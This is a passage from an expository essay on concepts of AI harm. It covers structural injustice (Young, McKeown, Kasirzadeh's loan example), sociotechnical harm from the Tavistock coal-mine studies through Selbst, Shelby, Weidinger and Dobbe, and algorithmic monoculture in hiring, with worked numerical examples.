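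These findings about chatbots neither confirm nor refute the claim about society. On Sharma and colleagues' definition, even a prisoner can be situationally empowered by understanding their situation and acting on their own values within it. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with how much people can influence the systems they live in, and such a prisoner has very little influence.

Even if the rates fell to zero, and every user had accurate beliefs and acted on their own values, AI could still take their jobs, and their government could still stop needing their taxes. Software development, for example, made up about 40% of the conversations and had one of the lowest rates. But AI could take over programmers' work and leave them with no bargaining power without any problem appearing in the conversations in which it wrote their code.

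High rates wouldn't prove the societal claim either. Millions of people could hold false beliefs while employers still needed their labour and politicians still needed their votes. Sharma and colleagues agree that the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

They do suggest one link. Before AI replaces people outright, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If the people on those teams let AI make their value judgments, more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want. Testing this would require evidence of what these teams produce and whether they do outcompete people working alone, which single conversations can't provide.

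Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that are more directly relevant to their claim. These include AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the share of the most popular content that people still create. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of laws and whether democratic processes still affect policy.

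## What is structural injustice, and how is it applied to AI?

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether the economy and the state will keep responding to people, and deliberately leave aside whether these systems are just. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young worked on that second question. Her main example is Sandy, a single mother of two who works in a shopping mall. Sandy's landlord decides to sell the building she lives in, so she has to look for another home and ends up close to homelessness.

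This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. The landlord has a legal right to sell, other landlords charge what tenants will pay, and the mall pays what workers will accept. Young thought that Sandy still suffers a wrong, one different from both a swindle by one person and a government policy that targets people like her.

Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, quotes Young's definition. A structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups of people "under systematic threat of domination or deprivation" while letting others dominate or have wide opportunities to develop and use their abilities.

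The idea is older than Young's phrase. In 1969 Johan Galtung wrote that violence is present when something keeps people's physical and mental condition below what it could be. He called the violence "structural" rather than direct when nobody in particular commits it and it shows up as unequal power and unequal life chances. Paul Farmer later applied the term to Haitians who lost fertile land to a water scheme, moved to poorer land and fell ill from poverty. In a chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown, 2024), the philosopher Jonathan Wolff finds Galtung's concept virtually identical to Young's and struggles to see what the word "violence" adds beyond rhetorical effect.

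### What the term adds to "risk"

Calling Sandy's situation a structural injustice means judging it to be wrong, while estimating a risk does not. Wolff shows what that judgement requires by describing structural harms that may not be unjust. Suppose everyone in a town heats their home with fallen wood, and the smoke makes them all ill. Many reasonable choices have added up to a serious harm, but it isn't obvious that anyone has suffered an injustice. To call it one, a critic would need a further reason, such as that the smoke mostly reaches people who were already badly off.

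Young's definition also involves a comparison between groups, because the processes that threaten some people benefit others. Wolff doubts that this should be a strict requirement. If somebody clearly gained from Sandy's loss, that person would owe her compensation, and her case would no longer raise the puzzle of a wrong without a wrongdoer. He would focus on severe vulnerability, whether or not anyone gains from it. But the case he finds most obviously unjust, harm to a group that is already disadvantaged, still involves a comparison. A risk need not involve one, since something like an asteroid could threaten everybody equally.

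Finally, the judgement applies to the present, because Young considers the threat to Sandy already part of the wrong. Jugov (2025), reviewing the collection *What is Structural Injustice?*, goes further and suggests that racist or sexist structures might be unjust even if nobody could detect any harm from them.

### Liability and shared responsibility

When something goes wrong, people usually look for whoever caused it and ask whether that person was at fault. Young called this the liability model. It works well for fraud but is of little use in Sandy's case. Young also noted that blaming one person tends to absolve everyone else.

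She proposed a "social connection model" for cases like Sandy's. Everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to change them. This responsibility concerns what people should do next, and Young thought they could meet it only by acting together. It varies with four things:

- **Power:** how much influence a person has over the process. A city official can do more about rents than a shop assistant can.
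- **Privilege:** how much a person benefits from the current arrangement, as homeowners do when prices rise.
- **Interest:** how much a person stands to gain from change. This gives even Sandy some responsibility.
- **Collective ability:** whether a person belongs to a group, such as a union or a church, that can already organize its members.

Wolff explains how an unjust arrangement could last without anyone planning it. Powerful people change customs and rules whose side effects hurt them, but they may not notice side effects that hurt only others. Over time, the surviving rules tend to be those that suit the powerful. This explanation assumes that some people could change the rules if they wanted to.

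### Pure, avoidable and deliberate

Maeve McKeown develops that last point in her chapter of the same collection, arguing that Young's account lacks an analysis of power. A landlord has power over a tenant before either of them does anything, because courts and police will enforce an eviction. She compares this to a teacher's power to grade. Grades matter to students only because parents, universities and employers take them seriously, so the teacher would lose this power if they stopped. Landlords can likewise lose some of their power over tenants if the state changes property law or offers tenants social housing, which makes them less dependent on landlords.

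McKeown therefore distinguishes three types of structural injustice.

- **Pure:** nobody intends or can foresee the injustice, and nobody has the power to remedy it.
- **Avoidable:** the injustice is foreseeable, and powerful agents could remedy it but don't.
- **Deliberate:** powerful agents keep the injustice going because they benefit from it.

Young's description of Sandy's situation fits the pure type, but McKeown classifies housing deprivation as avoidable. She draws partly on Matthew Desmond's research on eviction. In American housing courts, 90% of landlords have a lawyer and 90% of tenants do not. A program that provided legal aid to families in the South Bronx between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86% of cases. Some of those families might have kept their homes anyway, but the figure makes it hard to argue that nothing can be done. McKeown's example of the deliberate type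 is sweatshop labor, where she says multinational companies lobby to keep wages low.

In McKeown's pure cases, nobody is to blame, and only Young's shared responsibility remains. In the other two types, powerful agents are at fault for failing to act or for actively preserving the injustice. So McKeown's use of "structural" doesn't imply that nobody is at fault, whereas Google DeepMind's use of it in its summary of structural risk does.

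The boundaries between the types are less clear than they appear in the list. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, objects that McKeown leaves "injustice" undefined and doesn't analyze intention closely enough. Suppose a company lobbies against a minimum wage to save money, knowing that its workers will stay poor. Whether this is deliberate depends on whether a known side effect counts as intended, which is the problem of oblique intent that came up in the debate about accidents and misuse. Jude Browne, McKeown's co-editor, suggests in a chapter that an injustice could instead be defined as structural when it is impossible to trace to particular culprits. An injustice such as discrimination may then change from structural to fault-based if it becomes traceable.

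### A fair loan in an unfair city

Researchers who study algorithmic fairness try to keep computer systems from making biased decisions, usually with a mathematical test. A well-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labeled Black people high-risk about twice as often as white people. The program's defenders replied that at each risk score, about the same percentage of Black and white defendants went on to reoffend. The two sides used different tests, but both measured how the program distributes its scores and errors.

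Kasirzadeh, who later wrote the account of "accumulative" AI risk, thinks this question is too narrow and adapts Young's example to show why. Mandy is a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company's well-paid employees have driven up housing costs. Her landlord evicts her so that he can renovate and charge more. She can't afford another apartment, so she applies for a bank loan. The bank uses an algorithm supplied by the company to decide who gets one. Under public pressure, the company has made the algorithm satisfy a standard fairness test. Mandy receives the maximum loan, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice.

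But Mandy still has a low income and an unaffordable rent, and now she will probably build up debts. The loan decision was fair by the chosen test, but it may have left her worse off in the long run. The test didn't measure this because it covered only how the algorithm allocated loans. Kasirzadeh wants the people who design such systems to use Young's four considerations too. For example, someone with the power to choose a fairness test should also ask whether passing it would help address the injustice around the decision.

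Kasirzadeh designed this imaginary story so that the loan does not help Mandy. In a city with cheaper housing, the same loan might have solved her problem. The example shows that a fair decision can leave an injustice in place, but not how often this happens. Kasirzadeh treats the two kinds of justice as complementary and would keep fairness tests.

Kasirzadeh's example also fits McKeown's theory better than Young's. She writes that the injustice arises from many people's arguably blameless actions, but she identifies the company as its key cause and mentions the mayor and city council as other powerful actors. If these actors could have prevented the housing shortage, it was avoidable, and they may be to blame.

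*Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (2022) applies the concept to healthcare. It describes AI bias as a form of structural injustice that exists when AI systems interact with other social factors and make existing inequalities worse.

### When equal treatment widens a gap

In *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024), Zhang and Anette Hosoi turn this kind of argument into a mathematical model of mortgage lending. Each applicant has a probability, *p*, of paying on time. The bank lends to everyone whose *p* is above a threshold, regardless of group. The causal chain has three links.

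1. The bank approves or rejects the applicant. If it rejects them, their *p* stays the same.
2. An approved borrower pays on time or pays late. Paying on time raises their *p* by an amount *k*, because they build up credit and wealth. Paying late lowers it by *c* × *k*, where *c* measures how harsh the penalty is.
3. The borrower's new *p* determines how the bank treats them next time.

The expected change for an approved borrower is therefore *kp* − *ck*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If a late payment does twice as much damage as an on-time payment does good, the loan hurts borrowers on average when their chance of paying on time is below two in three.

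Suppose Ana has a 90% chance of paying on time and Ben has a 60% chance. Let *k* be 5 percentage points.

| | Harsh penalty (*c* = 2) | Milder penalty (*c* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's expected change | +3.5 points | +4 points |
| Ben's expected change | −1 point | +1 point |
| Gap between them, at first 30 points | 34.5 points | 33 points |

With the harsh penalty, the bank could reject Ben, but Ana would still move ahead and the gap would grow to 33.5 points. The bank could stop the gap from growing only by rejecting Ana as well, which wouldn't help Ben. Zhang proves more generally that if one group starts with better repayment chances across the whole range, no single threshold will make the other group's average rise faster, as long as nobody reaches 0% or 100%.

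Zhang uses "structural intervention" to mean changing *c* instead of the threshold. Credit agencies could reduce the damage from a single late payment, or lenders could let borrowers postpone payments in a crisis. In the example, this turns Ben's expected loss into a gain. The gap still grows at first, but nobody can rise above 100%, so people who start lower can eventually catch up. When Zhang simulated lending with data on mortgage applicants in Massachusetts, Black and white applicants both moved toward certain repayment whenever *c* was below 1.

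Zhang also compared cutting the penalty for everyone with cutting it only for the disadvantaged group. In the simulations, the targeted cut did better when policymakers cared more about total gains. When they strongly preferred equal outcomes, changing the threshold was often the better policy, because the bank could make the groups more equal by holding back the better-off one.

The model is simple, and Zhang points out that penalties for late mortgage payments are fairly lenient compared with those for some other debts. The model may fit renters better, since one missed payment can lead to an eviction filing. The equations also can't show that the gap is unjust, because they would give the same results if the groups' starting positions differed for some innocent reason. On Zhang's account, the gap is an injustice because of the history of segregation and discrimination that helped produce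 it and the barriers that remain.

### Who could change AI benchmarks?

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) applies Young's and McKeown's ideas about structural injustice to AI research itself. A benchmark is a set of test questions with a method of scoring the answers. Companies use high scores to advertise their models, and researchers use them to show progress. Branford and Kraft argue that this practice involves four of the five "faces of oppression" that Young described in 1990.

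- **Exploitation:** many researchers work to improve scores, but large companies are best placed to turn the improvements into money and influence.
- **Marginalization:** researchers who can't afford enough computing power, or who work on less widely used languages, get little recognition.
- **Powerlessness:** even skilled researchers have little say over which tests count.
- **Cultural imperialism:** one group's idea of a correct or harmless answer becomes the standard for everyone.

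They cite a study of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. A company that wants a high score on such a benchmark has little reason to pay for data about other parts of the world.

Branford and Kraft see features of pure structural injustice here, because no single actor created the competition and most researchers mean well. But they classify the injustice as avoidable, because the harms are now foreseeable and the richest laboratories have enough influence to change the system.

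The first half of that argument is stronger than the second. A government can pass a housing law that binds every landlord, but if one AI company stopped reporting its scores, its competitors could keep reporting theirs, and customers might assume it had something to hide. Branford and Kraft accept that change will require collective action, and call on regulators to provide venues where people can contest evaluations. McKeown's comparison with the teacher suggests another route. Benchmarks have power partly because journals, journalists and customers accept them, so those groups could weaken a bad benchmark by ignoring it.

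"Oppression" may also be the wrong word for some people on the list. The poorly paid workers who label test data are in much the same position as Sandy. A university researcher whose work gets few citations may have a legitimate complaint, but usually isn't at risk of losing a home. Branford and Kraft acknowledge that such researchers don't fit Young's original account of powerlessness, which was about workers without professional status.

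### "Structural harm" as group disadvantage

Some writers on AI use "structural harm" for a narrower idea than Wolff's. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, gives the example of an AI system that rejects a job applicant for reasons tied to gender or race. The system may have no software bugs or security flaws. If it doesn't explain its decision, the applicant can't show what happened. Deepak P. fears that governments and companies will call such a system "safe" because its harm is invisible, and thinks they should have to reveal its code, training data and objectives, as well as the reasons for each decision.

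*The Social Responsibility Stack*, the engineering framework mentioned earlier, also uses the term for group disadvantage. It traces these harms, which don't require malicious intent, to poor data, unequal institutions and entrenched bias. It puts feedback loops and failures of coordination in a separate category, "emergent harms", though an AI safety researcher who followed Kilian would call many of them structural. A search for "structural" will therefore find work on discrimination in the literature on injustice and work on competitive races in the literature on AI safety.

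The two texts also disagree about intent. Deepak P. argues that a "safe" label could hide AI that is "intentionally harmful", such as racist policing algorithms. Neither text makes much use of Young's idea that decent people following ordinary rules can produce an injustice. *The Social Responsibility Stack* proposes, among other remedies, limits on how far error rates may differ between groups. Mandy's lender passed this sort of test, although the framework also requires designers to study a system's wider social effects.

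### Does a shared responsibility bind anyone?

If everyone is responsible for Sandy's situation, each person can wait for someone else to act. According to Jugov, Martha Nussbaum objected that Young gives people a "free pass" for what they failed to do in the past. A government that is never blamed for having ignored homelessness has less reason to deal with it now.

David Estlund (2020), in *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, asks a related question: can there be an injustice if nobody has done anything wrong? The puzzle is an old one, and the paper begins with a 1971 newspaper report about Catholic bishops who were considering whether the Church's idea of sin should include structural injustice.

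Young replies that shared responsibility need not be equal or optional. Under her four considerations, people with power and privilege have more of it, while people in weak positions may be able to do little more than organize and put pressure on the powerful. Catherine Lu, another contributor to the collection, points out that Young also thought people "can and should be criticized" for not doing their part. Jugov reports that, on Lu's reading, Young avoided the language of blame for the practical reason that it makes cooperation harder. This answers part of the objection, but the four considerations don't determine how much anyone has to do, so a landlord who signs one petition could claim to have done enough.

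McKeown responds by naming the agents who could end the injustice and holding them morally responsible if they don't. This gives Nussbaum most of what she wanted in avoidable and deliberate cases. It doesn't help in pure cases, where by definition no agent has enough power to end the injustice.

Another reply is that a structural injustice is just many individual wrongs added together, so everyone who takes part is doing something wrong. According to Jugov, Andrea Sangiovanni supports a view of this kind with a thought experiment in which fifty million people each have a switch, and a victim is tortured only if all of them flip their switches. Browne defends Young by arguing that structural injustice is different, because everyone with a switch knows how to avoid taking part, while people who buy clothes or rent out apartments may know that they are contributing to an injustice and still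 not know how to stop.

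## What makes a harm "sociotechnical"?

People call a harm "sociotechnical" when technology and its social setting produce it together. Mandy, the loan applicant in Kasirzadeh's example, will probably end up in debt because an algorithm approved the maximum loan and she can't afford the rent in her city. The word is much older than AI ethics and comes from research on British coal mines.

### Two ways to run the same machines

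After the Second World War, British coal mines brought in more machinery, but productivity didn't rise to match. Miners left for factory jobs, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls how the Tavistock Institute, a research organization in London, came to study this. Ken Bamforth, a former miner who was training there, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found that the men on a new seam had, unusually, organized themselves into small groups that swapped jobs and shifts and needed little supervision. The groups had few accidents and produced a lot of coal.

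Before mechanization, miners had often worked in small, independent groups. The "longwall" method had replaced these with a large team working one long stretch of coal, in which each man did a single task and supervisors coordinated the work. Trist and Bamforth (1951) examined how this affected the miners in *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*. According to Trist, the regional coal board did not want the paper to mention the new seam, because it feared that miners elsewhere would expect the same freedom.

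In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces that used the same cutting technology in the same seam, so the machines alone could not explain any difference in outcomes. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, and each group was paid only for its own task. On the "composite" face, 41 men shared their pay equally, rotated between tasks and decided among themselves who did what.

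The conventional groups created extra work for one another. For example, the fillers, who shoveled coal onto a conveyor, left an average of 11% of it behind. The pullers had to clear it before they could move the conveyor forward. They didn't object, because they got paid extra for it. The composite team had no reason to leave a mess for the next shift, since extra work brought its members no extra money.

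| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Working time spent on extra tasks, such as clearing up after other groups | 32% | Under 1% |
| Shifts missed for any reason | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts missed because of accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The output figures take into account the conventional face's less efficient haulage system. Trist and colleagues compared only one face of each kind, so they thought the results showed the direction of the effect but not necessarily its size. They expected the best conventional faces to outperform the worst composite ones.

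Trist's colleague Fred Emery later called the underlying principle "joint optimization". Designers should plan the machinery and the organization of work together, because optimizing either one alone makes the whole perform worse. A mine manager who compared only the cutting machines would have found no difference between the two faces.

### From coal faces to courtrooms

Selbst, boyd and colleagues brought this way of thinking to researchers who try to make machine learning fair in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). As they acknowledge, scholars such as Lucy Suchman and Phil Agre had already criticized AI research along similar lines in the 1990s.

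"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" criticizes abstraction, the programmer's habit of describing a system only by its inputs and outputs. Abstraction makes software easier to write and reuse, but it can leave out the people who determine whether the result is fair. The paper describes five "traps" that follow from this habit. Researchers may fail to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair (the framing trap), move a tool to a setting that it doesn't suit (portability), reduce fairness to a formula (formalism), overlook how people change their behavior in response to a tool (ripple effect), or assume that the best solution must involve technology (solutionism).

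The paper's example of the framing trap is a program that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date. The program gives its score to a judge, who decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. Suppose the program recommends detention for 30 out of every 100 Black defendants and 30 out of every 100 white defendants. The judge follows all the recommendations for Black defendants but releases 10 of the 30 white defendants. The court now detains 30% of one group and 20% of the other, although the program passed a test for equal treatment.

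However much that test improved, it would miss the problem if it covered only the program's recommendations. Selbst and colleagues conclude that fairness is a property of the court, not the software. They accept that nobody can model everything that affects a court, so they suggest including at least one social element, such as the judge's decisions, and stating clearly what the analysis leaves out.

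### A list of sociotechnical harms

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, by Renee Shelby and colleagues, gives an organized list of sociotechnical harms. The phrase "sociotechnical harm" was already in use, and it was one of the terms they searched for in a large database of computing research in 2022, along with "algorithmic harm" and "data harm". They found 85 articles this way and another 125 sources through citations and the websites of relevant organizations. They then excluded 38 that were unsuitable or unavailable in full, which left 172.

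Two researchers recorded every description of harm in these sources. The team then merged descriptions that meant the same thing, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and sorted the rest into broader themes. They kept terms that were already well established and ended up with five types of harm.

- **Representational harm** reinforces unjust beliefs about social groups. For example, an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returned a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women.
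- **Allocative harm** deprives people of resources or opportunities, as when a hiring system favors men's résumés.
- **Quality-of-service harm** occurs when a product works worse for some groups. One study of speech recognition found word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.
- **Interpersonal harm** damages relations between people, or a person's sense of control. One woman's former boyfriend kept appearing wherever she went, and she later discovered that a second person was connecting to her car through its app.
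- **Social system harm** affects a society's institutions, culture, economy or environment. An example is the use of bots to make a political opinion look more popular than it is.

The last type overlaps most with the other terms for AI harm. It includes flash crashes, which worry people who study financial stability, and technological unemployment, which the International AI Safety Report counts as a systemic risk. It also includes people's loss of political power, which is part of gradual disempowerment, and the entrenchment of inequality, which is central to structural injustice. Shelby and colleagues say that such harms often appear indirectly and need not come from any single incident, and AI safety researchers say much the same about structural risks.

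But this type is also one of the least settled. The first three types have names that computing researchers had largely agreed on, and each covers 10 to 14 initial codes, which are labels for individual kinds of harm in the sources. Social system harm covers 68, and it emerged as a type only as the team sorted them. Its breadth helps a designer who wants a checklist, but makes it less useful for explaining how these harms come about, because a flash crash and the spread of a cultural stereotype have little in common besides their scale.

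The numbers count the ways researchers have described harm, mostly in academic papers with a Western outlook, so they also don't show how common each harm is. The team warns that a fixed list can discourage people from imagining harms not on it.

### Three uses of one word

"Sociotechnical" has at least three uses in this literature.

1. **A claim about causes:** technology and social conditions produced the harm together.
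2. **A class of harms:** the harm belongs on a list like the one above.
3. **A research approach:** people should study a technology along with its users and the institutions around it.

The blackout described earlier, in which a company shortened its tests to keep up with a competitor, shows how these can differ. The claim about causes is true of it, because the model's flaw, the race and the utility's decision to let the model run the grid all contributed. The blackout is harder to place in the class of harms, since none of the five types obviously fits a power cut. A researcher could take a sociotechnical approach by interviewing the grid's operators, even if they turned out to have done nothing wrong and better software would have prevented the blackout.

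Almost every AI harm is sociotechnical in the causal sense. If a factory robot with a faulty sensor injures a worker, somebody also decided how close the worker would stand. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to plan an attack, the harm depends on the terrorist's motives and access to materials as well as on the chatbot's answers. Even if an AI system escaped human control, people would have built it and connected it to other computers. Shelby and colleagues say that harms from algorithmic systems generally arise from the interplay of technical and social factors. If so, calling a harm from an algorithmic system "sociotechnical" doesn't distinguish it from other harms from such systems.

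The word then seems useless for sorting harms by their causes, since it applies to all of them, but it can still draw attention to ways of preventing them. All ordinary fires need oxygen, so "oxygen fires" would be a useless category. A firefighter who forgot about oxygen would still miss a good way to put a fire out. Similarly, the court in the example might keep adjusting its software for years if nobody looked at what the judge did with the scores.

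The causal claim is more informative when it names the social condition that mattered. The coal study did this by comparing different ways of organizing work with the same cutting technology. Calling Mandy's debt a sociotechnical harm tells the reader very little. It is more informative to claim that the same loan would not have left her in debt in a city with cheaper housing, and that claim could turn out to be false.

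Emery had proposed a different limit on the word in 1959. According to Trist, he wanted to reserve it for organizations that depend directly on equipment and materials to produce something, as a mine does. He excluded organizations concerned mainly with social norms, power or the structure of society, even if they used some technology on the side. This definition would be clearer, but it would probably exclude criminal courts. Researchers who worry about algorithms in courts and welfare offices could then not use the word in some of the cases where they most want to.

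### Evaluating more than the model

The research approach has also spread to AI safety. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes evaluating AI at three layers, each covering more of the setting in which people use the system. Its examples include misinformation and dangerous biological information.

| Layer | Misinformation | Dangerous biological information |
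|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the model tend to make false statements? | Can the model supply the information? |
| Human interaction | Do people believe the statements, for instance if a label says that AI produced them? | How hard is it for someone to put the information to harmful use? |
| Systemic impact | Do the statements reduce trust in shared media? | How might a resulting biological hazard spread? |

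A model can do badly at one layer and cause little harm at the next. If it often gets facts wrong but its users check everything, few people will believe its mistakes. Conversely, an effect on each user might be too small to detect in an experiment but matter a great deal across a whole country.

Weidinger and colleagues collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 2023. Most tested capabilities, few looked at human interaction or wider effects, and about three-quarters dealt only with text. Some later work fills part of the gap. For example, the 2026 study of disempowerment in conversations with Claude would belong mostly to the human interaction layer, because it examined how people used a system already available to them.

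"Systemic impact" uses "systemic" in yet another sense. It covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment, so it is fairly close to systemic risk in the deployment sense. But it also covers effects on much smaller systems, such as the way one hospital provides care.

### Is safety a property of a model?

In February 2025 Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, went further in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to that year's International AI Safety Report. Dobbe draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from interactions between equipment, people and organizations. Weidinger and colleagues also draw on system safety, and both papers rely heavily on the work of Nancy Leveson, one of the field's pioneers.

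In system safety, only a whole system in use can be safe or unsafe. The Report's glossary instead defined the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe thinks this confuses safety with reliability, which a single component can have on its own. A facial recognition program may work perfectly and still be dangerous if a government uses it to persecute a minority. Conversely, a weather model used in aviation can make mistakes without endangering anyone, because real-time measurements correct its forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

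These examples show that reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Testing a model on its own can still be useful. In almost any setting where the public can use it, a model that readily explains how to make a nerve agent is more dangerous than one that refuses. Dobbe accepts that making a model more reliable might help, but says developers can't call it safe on that basis.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because nobody can specify safety requirements for a system without knowing where people will use it. That is a good reason not to certify a model as safe for every purpose, but a weaker reason to think that general-purpose technology can't be used safely at all. Electricity has many uses, and countries manage its dangers with separate rules for bathrooms, factories and power lines. Dobbe's practical advice is more moderate than the slogan,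 suggesting that in many settings where mistakes could kill people, organizations may do better with simpler models that engineers can analyze.

Treating users as part of the system could also make it easier to blame them, as Dobbe anticipates. The Report described harm from malfunctions as "unintended", apparently meaning unintended by users. Dobbe argues that once developers know a model tends to fail in a certain way, they can foresee the harm and should be responsible for preventing it. Ordinary users often have no realistic way to spot the fault. A sociotechnical explanation can therefore include many people even if some are much more responsible than others.

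### People inside and outside the system

The older tradition of workplace design has continued alongside the newer work on AI. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, examined how well the two fit together. Human-centered AI is a movement to design AI around the needs and rights of the people it affects. From 795 papers found in a literature search, Herrmann selected 13 that were useful for an overview of the movement's guidelines, then added five from their reference lists. He grouped the papers' recommendations into eight areas, including transparency, autonomy and fairness, and compared these with eight rules of thumb for sociotechnical design. He and two co-authors had earlier checked those rules against 306 problems from fields such as health care and manufacturing.

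The two sets agree most clearly that people should be able to see what a system is doing and why. But the AI guidelines tend to focus on software features, such as one that explains each output. Herrmann points out that an organization can also help by giving confused users an expert to ask. He thinks the guidelines neglect how good working practices could make up for the shortcomings of AI.

They also differ over human control. Some AI guidelines recommend a stop button, but Herrmann warns that stopping an automated process completely can be risky if some people involved don't know it has stopped. He prefers temporary interventions that users can easily reverse, and thinks staff need the time and authority to make them.

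The sociotechnical tradition has its own gap, which is fairness to outsiders. It developed to improve working life, so its methods focus on people who are part of the system, like the miners. Defendants and loan applicants are outsiders, because other people run the system that makes decisions about them. Herrmann suggests adding a principle to make fairness to outsiders one of insiders' responsibilities.

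He compared written principles and did not test whether following them leads to better results. Following them would not necessarily protect Mandy. Her bank could give its staff varied work, clear information and the power to overrule the algorithm, and the staff could still approve a loan she will struggle to repay.

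## When do the terms describe the same thing?

Mandy's debt can count both as a sociotechnical harm and as part of a structural injustice, but for different reasons. Two terms can describe the same thing without having the same meaning. "The mayor" and "the tallest person in town" might describe the same woman now, but different people after an election. Three cases help to show when the terms for AI harm no longer describe the same thing: a hiring model that many employers share, the replacement of workers on a large scale, and one attacker who wants a biological weapon.

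### Ten employers and one hiring model

Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and it gives her the same result each time, the chance is one in ten. The expected number of wrong rejections is 10 × 0.1 = 1 in both cases.

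With 1,000 such applicants, employers would make about 1,000 wrong rejections in either case. Independent mistakes would affect about 650 people, most of whom would lose one or two chances. With the shared model, about 100 people would lose all ten chances and the other 900 would lose none. An auditor who checked only one employer would find the same 10% error rate in both cases.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies employers that can all use the same algorithm, a situation it calls algorithmic monoculture. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop if every plant is alike. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) gives the name "outcome homogenization" to cases where the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. Its measure is the share of people who fail everywhere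 divided by the share expected if decisions were independent. A score of 1 means people fail everywhere no more often than chance would predict, and the shared model in the example has a score of a billion.

In their experiments, models trained on the same data were reliably more likely to fail the same people. Building on the same large "foundation" model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. So two employers whose software is built on the same foundation model won't necessarily make the same mistakes.

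### What happens in real hiring

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. A model uses the results to recommend some applicants for the position, and employers typically reject the rest.

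Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations. The models rejected about 42% of applications on average. If every position had rejected 42% of its applicants independently, only about 1 in 6,000 people would have been rejected from all ten. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate in their own comparison and also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce.

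Few of these people faced the same model at different employers, since only 42 models served more than one employer. But the vendor reused each applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so different models often scored the same data. For comparison, the researchers reanalyzed an earlier study that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies, which probably screened applicants in various ways. In that study, applicants failed everywhere about as often as they would if each company decided independently. The two sets of jobs differed in other ways too, so the comparison suggests that the shared vendor mattered but doesn't prove it.

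The researchers also had pymetrics score a sample of 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant would have got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. People who failed everywhere they applied could therefore have got a recommendation by applying more widely, but they would have needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

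Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models rate résumés and then simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

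Some of that agreement may be justified, because some applicants are less suitable. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten language models before and after post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model's behavior. The models chose between two invented applicants at a time. The share of applicants whom at least nine models usually passed over rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% afterward. This seems to be mainly because post-training made the models give more weight to qualifications, so they agreed more about who was the better candidate.

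But post-training also made most of the models more biased against older applicants. Afterwards, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for applicants over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones. The ten-employer example counts only wrong rejections, whereas these studies count everyone the models rejected, so their figures are not error rates.

### Does a shared model put more people out of work?

The ten-employer example also assumes that each employer rejects a fixed share of applicants, even if it still has jobs to fill. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will end up without one whether or not employers share a model.

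Suppose two companies each need one worker and three people apply. If both companies use the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up. If they use different rankings, they still hire two people. Sharing a model can change who goes without a job, but not how many people do. Kim and colleagues also found that when they fixed the number of jobs in their simulation, the people who were hired got jobs they liked better if all employers used the same model. The best candidates received several offers and could choose.

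A small exception arises if employers all pursue the same few people and leave some jobs unfilled. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) examines whether employers could make outcomes less uniform by choosing their interviewees strategically.

This is a good reply to the claim that shared models cause unemployment, but it is less convincing as a reply to the worry that the same people will lose out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan expect any decent algorithm to consider new qualifications and recent work. But the pymetrics models scored only game results, which the vendor kept for most of a year. An applicant who earned a new certificate in that time would have got the same scores as before.

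### Which terms fit the hiring model?

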